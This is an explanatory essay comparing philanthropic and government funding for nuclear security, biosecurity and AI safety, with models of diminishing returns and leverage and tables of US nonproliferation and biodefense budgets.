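# What philanthropy adds to government spending on nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety

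## What does it mean for private money to matter beside a government budget?

Philanthropic money means gifts and grants from foundations and private donors. In nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety, it pays for research, training, advocacy and unofficial diplomacy, and occasionally for an operation that most people would expect a government to run. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on nuclear security and biosecurity, far more than donors do. In AI safety, however, donors currently outspend the state institutes, which are new and small.

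Nuclear security, narrowly defined, means keeping weapons and the material to make them away from thieves and terrorists, but funders usually also include arms control and the prevention of nuclear war. The main American agency is the National Nuclear Security Administration, a part of the Department of Energy that maintains US warheads and helps other countries secure or give up bomb material. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. Private funders include the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the grantmaker Ploughshares. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn founded in 2001, runs its own projects. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder, decided around 2020 to leave the field.

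Biosecurity means protection against biological attack (biodefense) and, more broadly, against natural epidemics (health security). In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services does much of this work. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention track outbreaks, and its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have no ordinary market. The Defense Department runs its own programmes. The large private funders are the Gates Foundation, the British Wellcome Trust and Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy.

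AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments work on it through AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Coefficient Giving is a leading donor in this field too. It expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Most of its money so far has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. AI companies also pay for safety research on their own models, but a comparison of donors with states has to count that company spending separately.

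### What the next dollar changes

The marginal effect of a gift is what one more dollar changes, which can be very different from the average effect of all the money spent so far. A programme that removed the last bomb material from a country may have been worth its full cost, but giving it another million dollars now would achieve nothing.

What a dollar changes depends on what would have happened without it. If another funder would have paid for the same work a year later, the gift made the work happen a year sooner. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that research is often like this. The average value of a piece of research would be the right measure of a gift's effect only if work not done today could never be done, and usually someone does it later.

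Some people try to estimate how likely a programme is to go unfunded without a particular charity. In *Revisiting leverage* (2018), the American charity evaluator GiveWell put that chance at about 70% for the next programme of preventive malaria medicine without Malaria Consortium. For the next distribution of bednets without the Against Malaria Foundation, it was only about 40%, because more funders stand ready to buy nets. GiveWell concedes that such figures are subjective guesses, though its staff have occasionally checked whether programmes they turned down found money elsewhere. That check is harder to run on an unofficial meeting between rival states, because there are rarely many similar meetings that went without a grant.

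### Diminishing returns

Money usually buys less as more of it arrives, because funders and researchers take the cheap and promising opportunities early. A common way to model this is a logarithmic curve. If R is the money already in a field and B the benefit, then

B = k × log(R) + c

where k measures how much the field matters and c is a constant. The slope of this curve is k/R (with natural logarithms), so the value of one more dollar falls in proportion to the money already there. A dollar in a field with $100 million is worth ten times as much as a dollar in an equally important field with $1 billion. Put differently, what counts is the percentage by which a gift enlarges the field, and every doubling is worth the same.

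To explain the curve's shape, Cotton-Barratt starts from a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, with about as many problems at each order of magnitude. He assumes that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones. Suppose ten problems cost $1 million each and another ten cost $10 million each. Researchers who begin with the easy ones solve them for $10 million, then spend $100 million solving the hard ones for the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore brings the same benefit as the last, and the same reasoning works for doublings.

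The result does not depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled researchers who don't know this and so work on all the problems at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising total spending from 200 units to 1,000 cut the value of an extra unit of spending to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under a logarithmic curve.

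Real-world evidence is thinner and comes mostly from science. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending on drug research grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be better than logarithmic at the start of a field's life and worse near the end. The rule also fails where a single discovery dwarfs all the others. Roland Wagner-Döbler, whom he cites, counted first-rate contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern, which flattens more slowly, in young ones. Because AI safety is young and the benefit of averting a nuclear war might well dwarf all others, the curve is only a convention for rough calculations in these fields.

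### A worked example

In a hypothetical field, the state spends $4 billion a year and donors spend $40 million. A new donor has $1 million to give.

If a private dollar pays for the same sort of work as a public one, the field has $4.04 billion, and a gift of $1 million adds about 0.025% to it. If donors pay only for work the state cannot do, the state's $4 billion is not part of the total, and the same gift adds 2.5% to a pool of $40 million. With logarithmic returns to funding, the gift is worth about a hundred times more in the second case.

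Most real cases fall in between, because some of the state's money goes to work like the donors' and the rest to something else. The comparison is very sensitive to how much:

| State money spent on the same work as the donors' | All money on that work | What $1 million adds | Value compared with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $4.04 billion | 0.025% | 1 |
| $400 million | $440 million | 0.23% | about 9 |
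| $40 million | $80 million | 1.25% | about 50 |
| None | $40 million | 2.5% | about 100 |

If only a tenth of a government's budget overlaps with what donors fund, a government that outspends donors a hundred to one outspends them ten to one on the work they share. Comparing a state's total with a donor's total is therefore not very informative until someone has checked which budget lines pay for the same things.

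The example's largest assumption is that the two kinds of work are equally important, i.e. that k is the same for both, and this may be false. If the work only donors can do is a tenth as important, the advantage falls from a hundredfold to tenfold, and if it is a hundredth as important, there is no advantage. A state might have left the work alone because it was not very important. The example also assumes that the government does not cut its own budget when donors give, and that the new million goes to projects about as good as the ones donors would normally fund next.

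The size of the gap also depends on the shape of the returns curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* notes that Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve, on which the value of an extra dollar falls with the 0.375th power of the money already there. The hundredfold gap in the example would shrink to between five and six times on that curve, and to tenfold on a square-root curve. An extra dollar is still worth more where there is less money on all of these curves, but the hundredfold figure depends on the logarithmic one and shouldn't be applied to a real field.

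### Leverage

Private donors often justify a small gift by the larger sums it brings in. Leverage, properly speaking, is money from others that a gift attracts and that would not have come without it. Even that money is not free, since its owner would have spent it on something. The value of a gift with leverage is therefore:

value of the gift itself + value of the money it attracts − value of what that money would have done elsewhere

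GiveWell illustrates the subtraction with an imaginary charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. The purchase causes the government to spend another $5,000 handing them out, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Otherwise, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something else that saved 250 lives. The charity's $5,000 therefore saved 750 additional lives, at about $6.67 each. Crediting the charity with all 1,000 lives would lower its cost per life to $5.

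Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a project and claims to have attracted two dollars for every one it gave. If each $1 million spent on the project produces 10 units of benefit, the foundation would credit its gift with 30 units. But suppose the government had already decided to contribute $1 million of the $2 million that followed. Only the other $1 million counts as leverage. It produces 10 units in the project, but would have produced 9 in the programme it came from. The gift therefore adds 10 + 10 − 9 = 11 units, a tenth more than the foundation's money produces by itself. If the diverted $1 million would have produced 12 units in its original programme, the total would be 8, which is less than the foundation would have achieved without attracting any other funding.

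Worse, the partner may be the one leveraging the donor. GiveWell's 2011 post *Leverage in charity* imagines 50 million donors who each give $1 on condition that all the others do too, so that each can claim leverage of 50 million to one. It also argues that high ratios deserve more suspicion than low ones. If a partner pays $9 for every $1 from a donor, the partner evidently wants the project and might well have covered the last tenth alone, in which case the donor has only saved it money. This is a problem for philanthropy alongside a government budget, where such ratios are easy to find.

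Still, some careful estimates do find leverage. Governments and drug companies bore roughly 60% of the costs of deworming programmes that the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative supported. Treating this money as free would have made the charity look 2.5 times as cost-effective as counting every cost. GiveWell reduced that multiple to 2 after allowing for what the money would have done otherwise. For the Against Malaria Foundation, it estimated a multiple of 0.8, because the charity's nets partly displaced other funders' spending. Both figures depend on a guess about what governments would otherwise have bought, and GiveWell says it has little confidence in that guess. Its method also leaves out long-run effects, such as a government taking over a programme that a charity has shown to work.

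### Why states leave gaps

The worked example depended on whether there is work that states cannot or will not pay for. Several features of government make it likely that such work exists.

By law, an American agency may spend money only on the purposes in its appropriation, the act in which Congress allows it to spend a stated sum. When Congress is late passing appropriations, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily funds agencies at about the previous year's level and generally stops them from starting anything new. Agencies also may not use their appropriations to lobby Congress, so officials who think their own mandate is wrong cannot pay for a campaign to change it. A foundation can fund research into a better mandate right away.

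Private money can also fill gaps that borders and secrecy leave in government work. An official who meets a counterpart from a hostile state speaks for a government, or seems to, but a retired general travelling on a foundation's grant can talk without committing anyone to anything. Intelligence agencies may know more than anyone about a foreign weapons programme but be unable to publish it, because that could expose their source. Analysts who work from commercial satellite images can publish their findings without that risk.

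Private money can also matter because donors do not face elections. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes the best-known version of this case in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He calls foundations plutocratic, since voters cannot remove a donor and no customer can take business elsewhere, and asks what could justify them in a democracy. His answer is discovery, by which he means testing ideas that governments are reluctant to try. Voters expect tested results and resent waste, so politicians risk losing votes if they back real experiments, which have to be able to fail. Foundations face neither voters nor shareholders and can wait decades for a result. They are too small to run a successful programme for a whole country, and Reich thinks their projects should instead "audition" for public budgets. His model is Andrew Carnegie's libraries. Carnegie paid for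 the buildings, usually on condition that the town provide a tenth of the sum each year, and the towns later took on the full cost.

*Open to Experimentation* (Millsap and Chilson, 2021) reviews a book on science funding whose author finds that government funders avoid risk because the press blames officials when a project fails. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich points to a bill the US Senate had just passed to defund nearly all the political science research that the National Science Foundation supported.

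The obvious objection is that the same foundation is a public body that funds research with uncertain results. Reich grants that governments can experiment. The more damaging doubt is whether private foundations use the freedom they have. Reich quotes several insiders who think they don't, including Edwin Embree, who complained in 1949 of "timid billions", and Waldemar Nielsen, who said foundations lag behind change. Reich's argument establishes that foundations are free to experiment, but he says he doesn't know whether they actually deliver discovery.

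Grants meant to attract government money can also fail. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving funded advocacy for more public spending on pandemic preparedness, but its *Hits-Based Giving* acknowledges that most of the proposed funding was never authorized. The organisation accepts such failures because it makes grants with a small chance of a very large result. This is reasonable in principle, since a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as preventing 500 for certain. But the whole portfolio then depends on a few successes, and a donor can always say that they are still to come.

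Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gives another reason in his interview with Smith. He says philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but which most people won't vote for and no clear market will fund. He has shrimp welfare and global health in mind as well as AI. The description fits nuclear security and biodefense less well, because most people do want protection from nuclear attacks and deadly diseases and already pay billions for it. But particular kinds of work in those fields, such as talking to an enemy or preparing for a pathogen nobody has seen yet, lack public support.

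Berger's argument about AI is different. He says governments will move more slowly than the technology and the state institutes have had trouble keeping staff, so donors can build up expertise that regulators may later hire. The claim is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in making it, having given $36 million to one group building such expertise, Redwood Research, in November 2025. Unlike a legal bar on lobbying, which keeps government money out of the donor's comparison for as long as the law stands, a slow start keeps it out only until governments catch up. After that, each private million adds a smaller share of the total.

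## How much do governments and foundations spend on nuclear security?

Governments have long outspent foundations on nuclear security. The United States alone spends roughly $3 billion a year on keeping nuclear weapons, bomb material and expertise from spreading. Foundations gave between $27 million and $84 million a year to all nuclear issues from 2016 to 2021. This private money can look negligible or essential, depending on which public spending it is compared with.

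### The nonproliferation budgets

The largest sum goes to the nonproliferation account of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). According to the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, Congress gave the account $2.367 billion for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), and the administration has requested $2.390 billion for fiscal 2027. Congress may approve a different amount. For fiscal 2026, it gave $82 million more than the $2.285 billion requested in the department's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025).

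Most of the money pays for technical work. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists plans to convert research reactors away from highly enriched uranium, which can be made into a bomb, and to remove uranium and plutonium from partner countries. The NNSA also builds satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, reviews about 10,000 export licence applications, and trains emergency teams to find and disable stolen or improvised bombs.

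The total has barely moved since fiscal 2025, but the administration wants to spend less of it on nuclear security in the narrow sense of guarding and removing nuclear material. Its request would cut the programme that guards material and stops smuggling from $525 million to $391 million, and the programme that removes or eliminates material from $328 million to $266 million. Counterterrorism and emergency response would gain $154 million. The guarding and removal programmes would have $656 million between them, over a third less than the $1.02 billion they had in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

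The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, runs Cooperative Threat Reduction, which began as a programme to secure nuclear material in the former Soviet Union. The department's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists $283 million for the programme in fiscal 2026 and a request for $221 million for fiscal 2027. These sums also cover work on biological and chemical weapons.

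The State Department's contribution is harder to isolate because a single account pays for nonproliferation, antiterrorism and landmine clearance. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY26 National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Bill Summary* proposed $870 million for the whole account, and USGLC's *FY26 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026) reports that the final law kept that amount. One White House spending schedule for the account, in OpenOMB's *Nonproliferation, antiterrorism, demining, and related programs*, lists $95 million for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and $70 million for intercepting terrorists.

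The NNSA account and Cooperative Threat Reduction total $2.65 billion for fiscal 2026. Adding the State Department's money for the IAEA brings the total to about $2.7 billion, and adding the department's entire account instead brings it to about $3.5 billion.

| US programme | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA nonproliferation account | $2,367 million | $2,390 million |
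| Of which: guarding and removing material | $853 million | $656 million |
| Of which: counterterrorism and emergency response | $531 million | $686 million |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | $283 million | $221 million |

The IAEA has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026 and expects total resources of €759 million, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Far less than €759 million goes to nuclear security, because most of the agency's work is in other areas, such as inspecting civilian sites and helping countries use nuclear technology for development. The agency pays for its security work from both the regular budget and a voluntary Nuclear Security Fund. In a 2026 statement, the EU described itself and its member states as major contributors to that fund.

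### Spending on the weapons

These sums are small compared with the cost of the weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the total US request for nuclear weapons at $87 billion for fiscal 2026 and $98 billion for fiscal 2027. Of the $98 billion, $71 billion is for the Defense Department, which buys the missiles, submarines and bombers, and $27 billion is for the warheads and the plants that make them. The NNSA's nonproliferation request equals about 2.4% of the $98 billion.

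People who want to show how little donors give often compare it with total government spending on nuclear weapons. Alexandra Toma, who directed the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, did so in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). Toma calculated that private donors would soon be giving $42 million a year while the US government spent $63.4 billion, a ratio of about 1 to 1,500. Against the NNSA's nonproliferation account, the ratio would be about 1 to 56.

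The nonproliferation budgets matter for diminishing returns because they show how much others already spend on aims like the donors' own. The weapons budget is irrelevant to that calculation, since a new submarine does not make the next arms control study any less useful, but it does show the size of what donors are trying to influence. An advocacy campaign that redirected a thousandth of the 2027 weapons request would move $98 million, more than foundations gave to nuclear issues in any year from 2016 to 2021. That is a reason to think advocacy could be worth funding, although spending less on the arsenal wouldn't necessarily make it safer.

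### What foundations give

The usual source of figures on private giving is the Peace and Security Funding Map, which Toma's group maintains with Candid, an organisation that collects data on grants. Its companion, the *Peace and Security Funding Index* by Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, covers grants from private foundations, public charities and community foundations across 24 issue areas, including nuclear issues. It leaves out gifts that individuals make directly to a charity, as well as what the Nuclear Threat Initiative spends on its own projects. The Map also includes US government grants, which anyone counting philanthropy has to filter out.

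A forecasting question, Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, reproduces the Map's annual totals up to 2021:

| Year | Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

These figures are second-hand and vary widely from year to year. Part of the reason may be that a foundation can award several years of funding at once, which raises the total for one year and lowers it for the next few. The latest year's figure may also have been incomplete when it was copied. The average Toma uses, about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, is therefore a better guide to the field's normal size than any single year, but it is out of date because the largest funder has since left.

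### The MacArthur Foundation leaves

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984. In 2015 it narrowed its giving to a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. One aimed to end the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that MacArthur put about $20 million a year into this work before announcing in late 2020 that it would stop. Valerie Chang, who headed the programme, said the foundation could no longer see a route to its goal. A February 2021 evaluation reached much the same conclusion, although Chang credited the grantees with useful policy proposals and with keeping diplomatic channels open.

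People in the field point to another cause. MacArthur had a new president, and its lead nuclear programme officer had just left for another foundation, so the programme had few defenders inside MacArthur.

In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, the arms control analyst Michael Krepon thought it was wrong to judge MacArthur's nuclear programme by whether all production of bomb material had ended by a deadline. He conceded that countries still make the material, but noted that homelessness, which MacArthur was moving on to, will also persist. He believed that big problems need steady management and that every year without a catastrophe is a success for the funders. Krepon was right that the deadline was a strange test for a programme whose grantees mostly tried to keep things from getting worse. But his own measure is too generous, because it counts every grant as a success, whatever it achieved,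 as long as there is no nuclear war. MacArthur had also supported his work, so he had a stake in the matter.

The MacArthur Foundation left the field slowly, paying out over $30 million between 2020 and 2023 through a final "capstone" programme. An early batch of $21.3 million went to 28 organisations, including $9.2 million to sustain dialogue on nuclear issues. The rest paid for recruiting a more diverse generation of experts, challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence, and studying how nuclear and climate risks interact. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* records 14 later grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges* dates the last awards to 2022, for projects due to finish in 2024.

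The main newcomer was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and makes grants. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants, to help lead a new programme, and expected to give about $10 million a year. MacArthur had averaged $15 million a year, so Toma estimated a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023. Researchers at the charity Founders Pledge had earlier put the gap at over $7 million, according to its *Explaining a small PPF grant on nuclear security*.

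The Carnegie Corporation stayed in the field, and in 2024 it gave $2 million to the Federation of American Scientists, one of MacArthur's last grantees, compared with $176,000 in 2022. This is only one grant, and it may have had nothing to do with MacArthur. Estimates from after MacArthur's exit put private funding for the whole field at $30–40 million a year.

### Was it 32%, 45% or 60% of the field?

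Estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear philanthropy include about 32%, about 45% and nearly 60%. All three can be right because they measure different things.

The 32% is a long-run average: $15 million a year from MacArthur out of $47 million in total, both from the Funding Map.

The figure of nearly 60% covers only 2021 and comes from *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), an opinion article by Toma and her colleague Istra Fuhrmann in The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Sixty percent of that year's $27.2 million is about $16 million, which is roughly what MacArthur usually gave. All the other funders together gave about $11 million, compared with $32 million in an average year. MacArthur's share rose because the other funders gave less, or at least because the Map had recorded less of their giving.

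MacArthur itself estimates that it provided about 45% of philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, most of them American. The foundation may also have used a larger figure for its own grants. Inside Philanthropy reports $20 million a year, which would be 43% of $47 million and would by itself account for most of the difference from 32%.

The 32% figure is the most useful of the three for judging what the field lost, because it describes a typical year. The 60% figure shows how vulnerable the field was by the time MacArthur left.

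### Does 1.2% measure the loss?

A commenter on an online forum argued that a large fall in private giving would not make the next private dollar much more valuable. If donors gave $47 million a year and the world spent about $4.04 billion on nuclear security, losing all philanthropy, not just MacArthur's, would cut total spending by only 1.2%.

The $4.04 billion is based on a guess, not a budget. Someone else had guessed that the total lay between $1 billion and $10 billion. The commenter treated those limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail, and used its mean. Using the median, $3.2 billion, would have given 1.5%.

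Official budgets allow a better test. The table below adds the same $47 million to different parts of US spending in fiscal 2026. (The years don't match, as the private figure is an older average, but government budgets have not moved enough to change the picture.)

| Government money counted | Amount | Philanthropy as a share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA programmes that guard and remove material | $853 million | 5.2% |
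| Whole NNSA nonproliferation account | $2,367 million | 1.9% |
| The same, plus Cooperative Threat Reduction | $2,650 million | 1.7% |
| The same, plus the State Department's whole account | about $3,520 million | 1.3% |
| All US nuclear weapons (requested) | $87,000 million | 0.05% |

The commenter's guess is about right as a claim about total spending. Including other governments' spending would lower the share further, to around 1.2% or below.

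The 1.2% figure is a much weaker measure of what the field would lose without private donors, because using it this way means treating a dollar spent guarding plutonium in a foreign warehouse as a substitute for a dollar spent criticising US nuclear policy. The part of the NNSA's account closest to the donors' work is Nonproliferation and Arms Control, at $212 million, and even that goes mostly to work such as export reviews, support for international inspections and technology to verify treaties. If all of it funded the same work as philanthropy, losing the donors would cut total funding for that work by 18%. If only a tenth did, the cut would be 69%. Nobody has measured the true overlap, but the loss could be as low as 1.2% only if nearly all government spending were a substitute for private grants, which the budget documents make very hard to believe.

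Policy research has funders other than philanthropy, although the donors' defenders claim otherwise. Pentagon offices and the national laboratories fund outside research, and defence contractors give to think tanks. Much of that money supports existing weapons programmes and conventional views, so it is a poor substitute for philanthropic funding of independent criticism. Advocacy has even fewer alternative funders, because the law bars agencies from lobbying.

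Fuhrmann and Toma give an example of private research that mattered. A reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for bombs was one obstacle to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. With a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, researchers at Princeton University proposed a redesign of the reactor's core, and Iran then made a proposal that would greatly reduce its plutonium output. The account comes from people whose job is to promote such grants, and government scientists could presumably have done the physics. But Iran may have found it easier to take up an idea from a university than one from the US government.

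Even if donors fund work that nobody else will pay for, MacArthur's exit did not necessarily make the next grant much more valuable. On Toma's figures, private funding would fall from $47 million to $42 million once Longview's money arrived. If returns are logarithmic and private funding does not overlap with government spending, the next dollar would be worth about 12% more than before. Starting from 2021, when private funding was much lower, the increase would be about 30%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with her prediction of a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", although some groups had few other major funders and would have suffered far more than average.

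Toma's stronger argument is that the field was short of money before MacArthur left, and that replacing the lost grants one for one would be a mistake. She thinks some funders had kept weak organisations on "philanthropic life support" out of loyalty or inertia. Founders Pledge adds that a donor who arrives during a shortage can change how a field works, because groups that need new money are more willing to reform. The logarithmic curve leaves out this influence, which could raise the value of a new grant by considerably more than 12%, or by less if the new donor's judgement is worse than the old one's.

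## How much do governments and foundations spend on biosecurity?

The US government reports spending about $12 billion a year on biodefense, more than four times its nonproliferation budget. Donors who work on catastrophic pandemics gave roughly $40 million in 2019 and probably give more now. The private share is around 1% or less if all federal biodefense spending is counted, but much larger if only money for preventing biological attacks and accidents is included.

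### Counting the federal money

American biodefense has no single account that most of its money passes through, as nuclear nonproliferation does. According to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024), 15 federal departments and nine independent agencies share the work. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) points out that each department negotiates its own budget request with the White House. As a result, no single request shows the total. The commission has called for a unified biodefense budget.

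Many of the programmes serve purposes besides biodefense. A hospital that trains its staff for mass emergencies is better prepared for both an anthrax attack and an earthquake. Anyone adding up the biodefense budget has to decide how much of that hospital's grant to include.

Researchers at what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security began publishing a yearly tally of US federal biodefense funding in 2004, originally titled "Billions for Biodefense". *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counts programmes with significant biodefense goals, but excludes programmes that deal only with pandemic flu, general disaster programmes that don't mention biodefense, and military programmes with no civilian use. On this definition, the president's budget request for fiscal 2014 included $6.69 billion for civilian biodefense.

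Only $835 million of the $6.69 billion, about 12%, was for programmes devoted solely to biodefense, such as the BioWatch system for detecting biological agents early. The rest was for programmes that also had other purposes, such as a National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that develops treatments for biological weapons agents but also pays for basic research on infectious disease. Sell and Watson count such programmes in full. The $6.69 billion is therefore the most the government could have planned to spend on biodefense under their definition, and the $835 million is the least.

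The yearly totals can also mislead because Congress sometimes provides several years' money at once. The total for fiscal 2009 was $8.2 billion, up from $5.5 billion the year before. Most of the rise was a $2.2 billion instalment for Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other weapons. The agencies had five years to use that money.

Estimates of spending depend on which programmes are included. For fiscal 2008, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted about $6.46 billion, a billion more than Sell and Watson. Their figures for the Department of Health and Human Services are almost identical, so the difference comes from other departments. Military programmes probably explain most of it, since Sell and Watson exclude those that protect only soldiers.

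The Johns Hopkins researchers later widened their scope from biodefense to health security, which also covers natural epidemics and chemical, radiological and nuclear emergencies. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimate $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017. This is almost double the $6.69 billion for 2014, mostly because the definition is broader. Only about 13% of the new total, or $1.6 billion, was for biosecurity, narrowly defined as protection against deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. Radiological and nuclear threats received about 20%, and over half went to programmes that prepare for several kinds of emergency at once.

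The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018) reports a request of $13.6 billion for health security in fiscal 2019, down from an estimated $14.24 billion in fiscal 2018. The 2018 edition covers nearly 200 programmes in 12 departments.

### The official count

In 2017, Watson and Watson complained that nobody in government kept a systematic account of this spending. Congress demanded one for biodefense in the defense act for fiscal 2021. The resulting report, the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023), gives $12.1 billion for fiscal 2022 and a request of $11.3 billion for fiscal 2023. No later official count by department seems to be public.

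| Department or agency | Fiscal 2022, enacted | Fiscal 2023, requested |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | $8,237 million | $6,689 million |
| Defense | $1,315 million | $1,720 million |
| Agency for International Development | $1,156 million | $1,217 million |
| Agriculture | $527 million | $593 million |
| Homeland Security | $429 million | $355 million |
| All others | $391 million | $699 million |
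| Total | $12,055 million | $11,273 million |

The official definition includes preparation for natural pandemics but leaves out classified programmes and emergency money for COVID-19. The budget office also counts dual-purpose programmes differently from Sell and Watson. If a hospital programme cost $900 million and spent a third of it on biological threats, Sell and Watson would count the whole $900 million and label it dual-purpose, while the budget office would count $300 million.

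The official method is better for a comparison with donors because it doesn't count an entire hospital programme as biodefense. But it relies on estimated percentages that the report does not list for each programme, whereas Sell and Watson show what they included.

The budget office also sorted the 2023 request by purpose. Preparedness, which includes developing and stockpiling drugs, accounted for $5.9 billion, and prevention for $264 million, or 2.3%. (The report's summary puts prevention at 6%, which does not match its table.) These figures are rough because the budget office divided a programme's money equally when it served several purposes, and could not assign $2.9 billion to any purpose.

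The Council on Strategic Risks' *Biodefense Budget Breakdown* (2023) visualises data on US biodefense investments. Estimates of US aid to other countries cover yet another set of spending. KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* puts that aid at $1.49 billion for fiscal 2023.

Some of this money also appears in nuclear budgets. Sell and Watson include the Defense Department's work with foreign biological laboratories, for which the 2014 request was $306 million. That work is part of Cooperative Threat Reduction, so adding a nuclear total to a biodefense total would count some dollars twice.

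### What the preparedness agency buys

The Department of Health and Human Services accounts for about two-thirds of the official total. Its agency most concerned with biological emergencies is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which oversees the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) and runs the Strategic National Stockpile of emergency medicines and equipment.

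Congress passed the department's budget on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year and after two funding lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026). The final operating plan from ASPR shows a total slightly higher than the year before:

| ASPR budget line | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,015 million | $1,050 million |
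| Project BioShield | $825 million | $850 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $980 million | $1,000 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $315 million | $308 million |
| Operations, preparedness and emergency response | $500 million | $485 million |
| Total | $3,635 million | $3,693 million |

BARDA's line includes $10 million for "Disease X", a name for a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. The operations line includes $240 million in grants to prepare hospitals.

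The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have a much larger budget, but most of it has little to do with biodefense. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists $9.2 billion in fiscal 2026 for the CDC's core programmes, which include cancer screening and chronic disease prevention. The administration's request for that year included $410 million for the CDC's work on drugs and vaccines for emergencies, less than 5% of that sum.

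### The countermeasures gap

Medical countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines, tests and other products that doctors would use after an attack or in an epidemic. Every year, ASPR must estimate how much money the health agencies need for them over five years. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published in July, puts the need at $53.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to 2029. If funding stays flat, the agencies will get about $20 billion, leaving a gap of $33.5 billion.

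BARDA accounts for most of the gap. It would get $33.2 billion over the three years, compared with $5.3 billion at flat funding. ASPR also wants to double or triple the stockpile's budget, partly because medicines expire. BARDA buys the first supplies of many products for the stockpile, which then has to pay for replacements. ASPR warns that products with no commercial market may disappear if the stockpile cannot afford them.

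The $33.5 billion is a poor measure of how underfunded biodefense is, because the agencies calculated their needs without weighing them against anything else the government might buy. ASPR states that the document does not replace the president's budget. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* instead proposes cutting BARDA's budget line by $396 million, although about $105 million of that would move to another office.

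The estimate of need also changes a lot between editions. ASPR had earlier put it at $79.5 billion for fiscal 2023 to 2027. The new five-year figure is $66.9 billion, partly because officials scaled back their plans for four products against anthrax, smallpox and Ebola. They did so because the earlier estimates were out of line with what Congress had historically provided and what companies could make, which suggests that the estimate is at least partly a negotiating position.

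The flat baseline is also too low. It assumes that the agencies keep getting what the administration requested for fiscal 2026, but Congress gave them more. BARDA, BioShield and pandemic influenza together got $2.2 billion rather than the requested $1.8 billion or so, and the stockpile got $1 billion rather than $750 million. Holding funding at the level Congress provided would add about $2 billion over three years and reduce the gap to roughly $31.5 billion.

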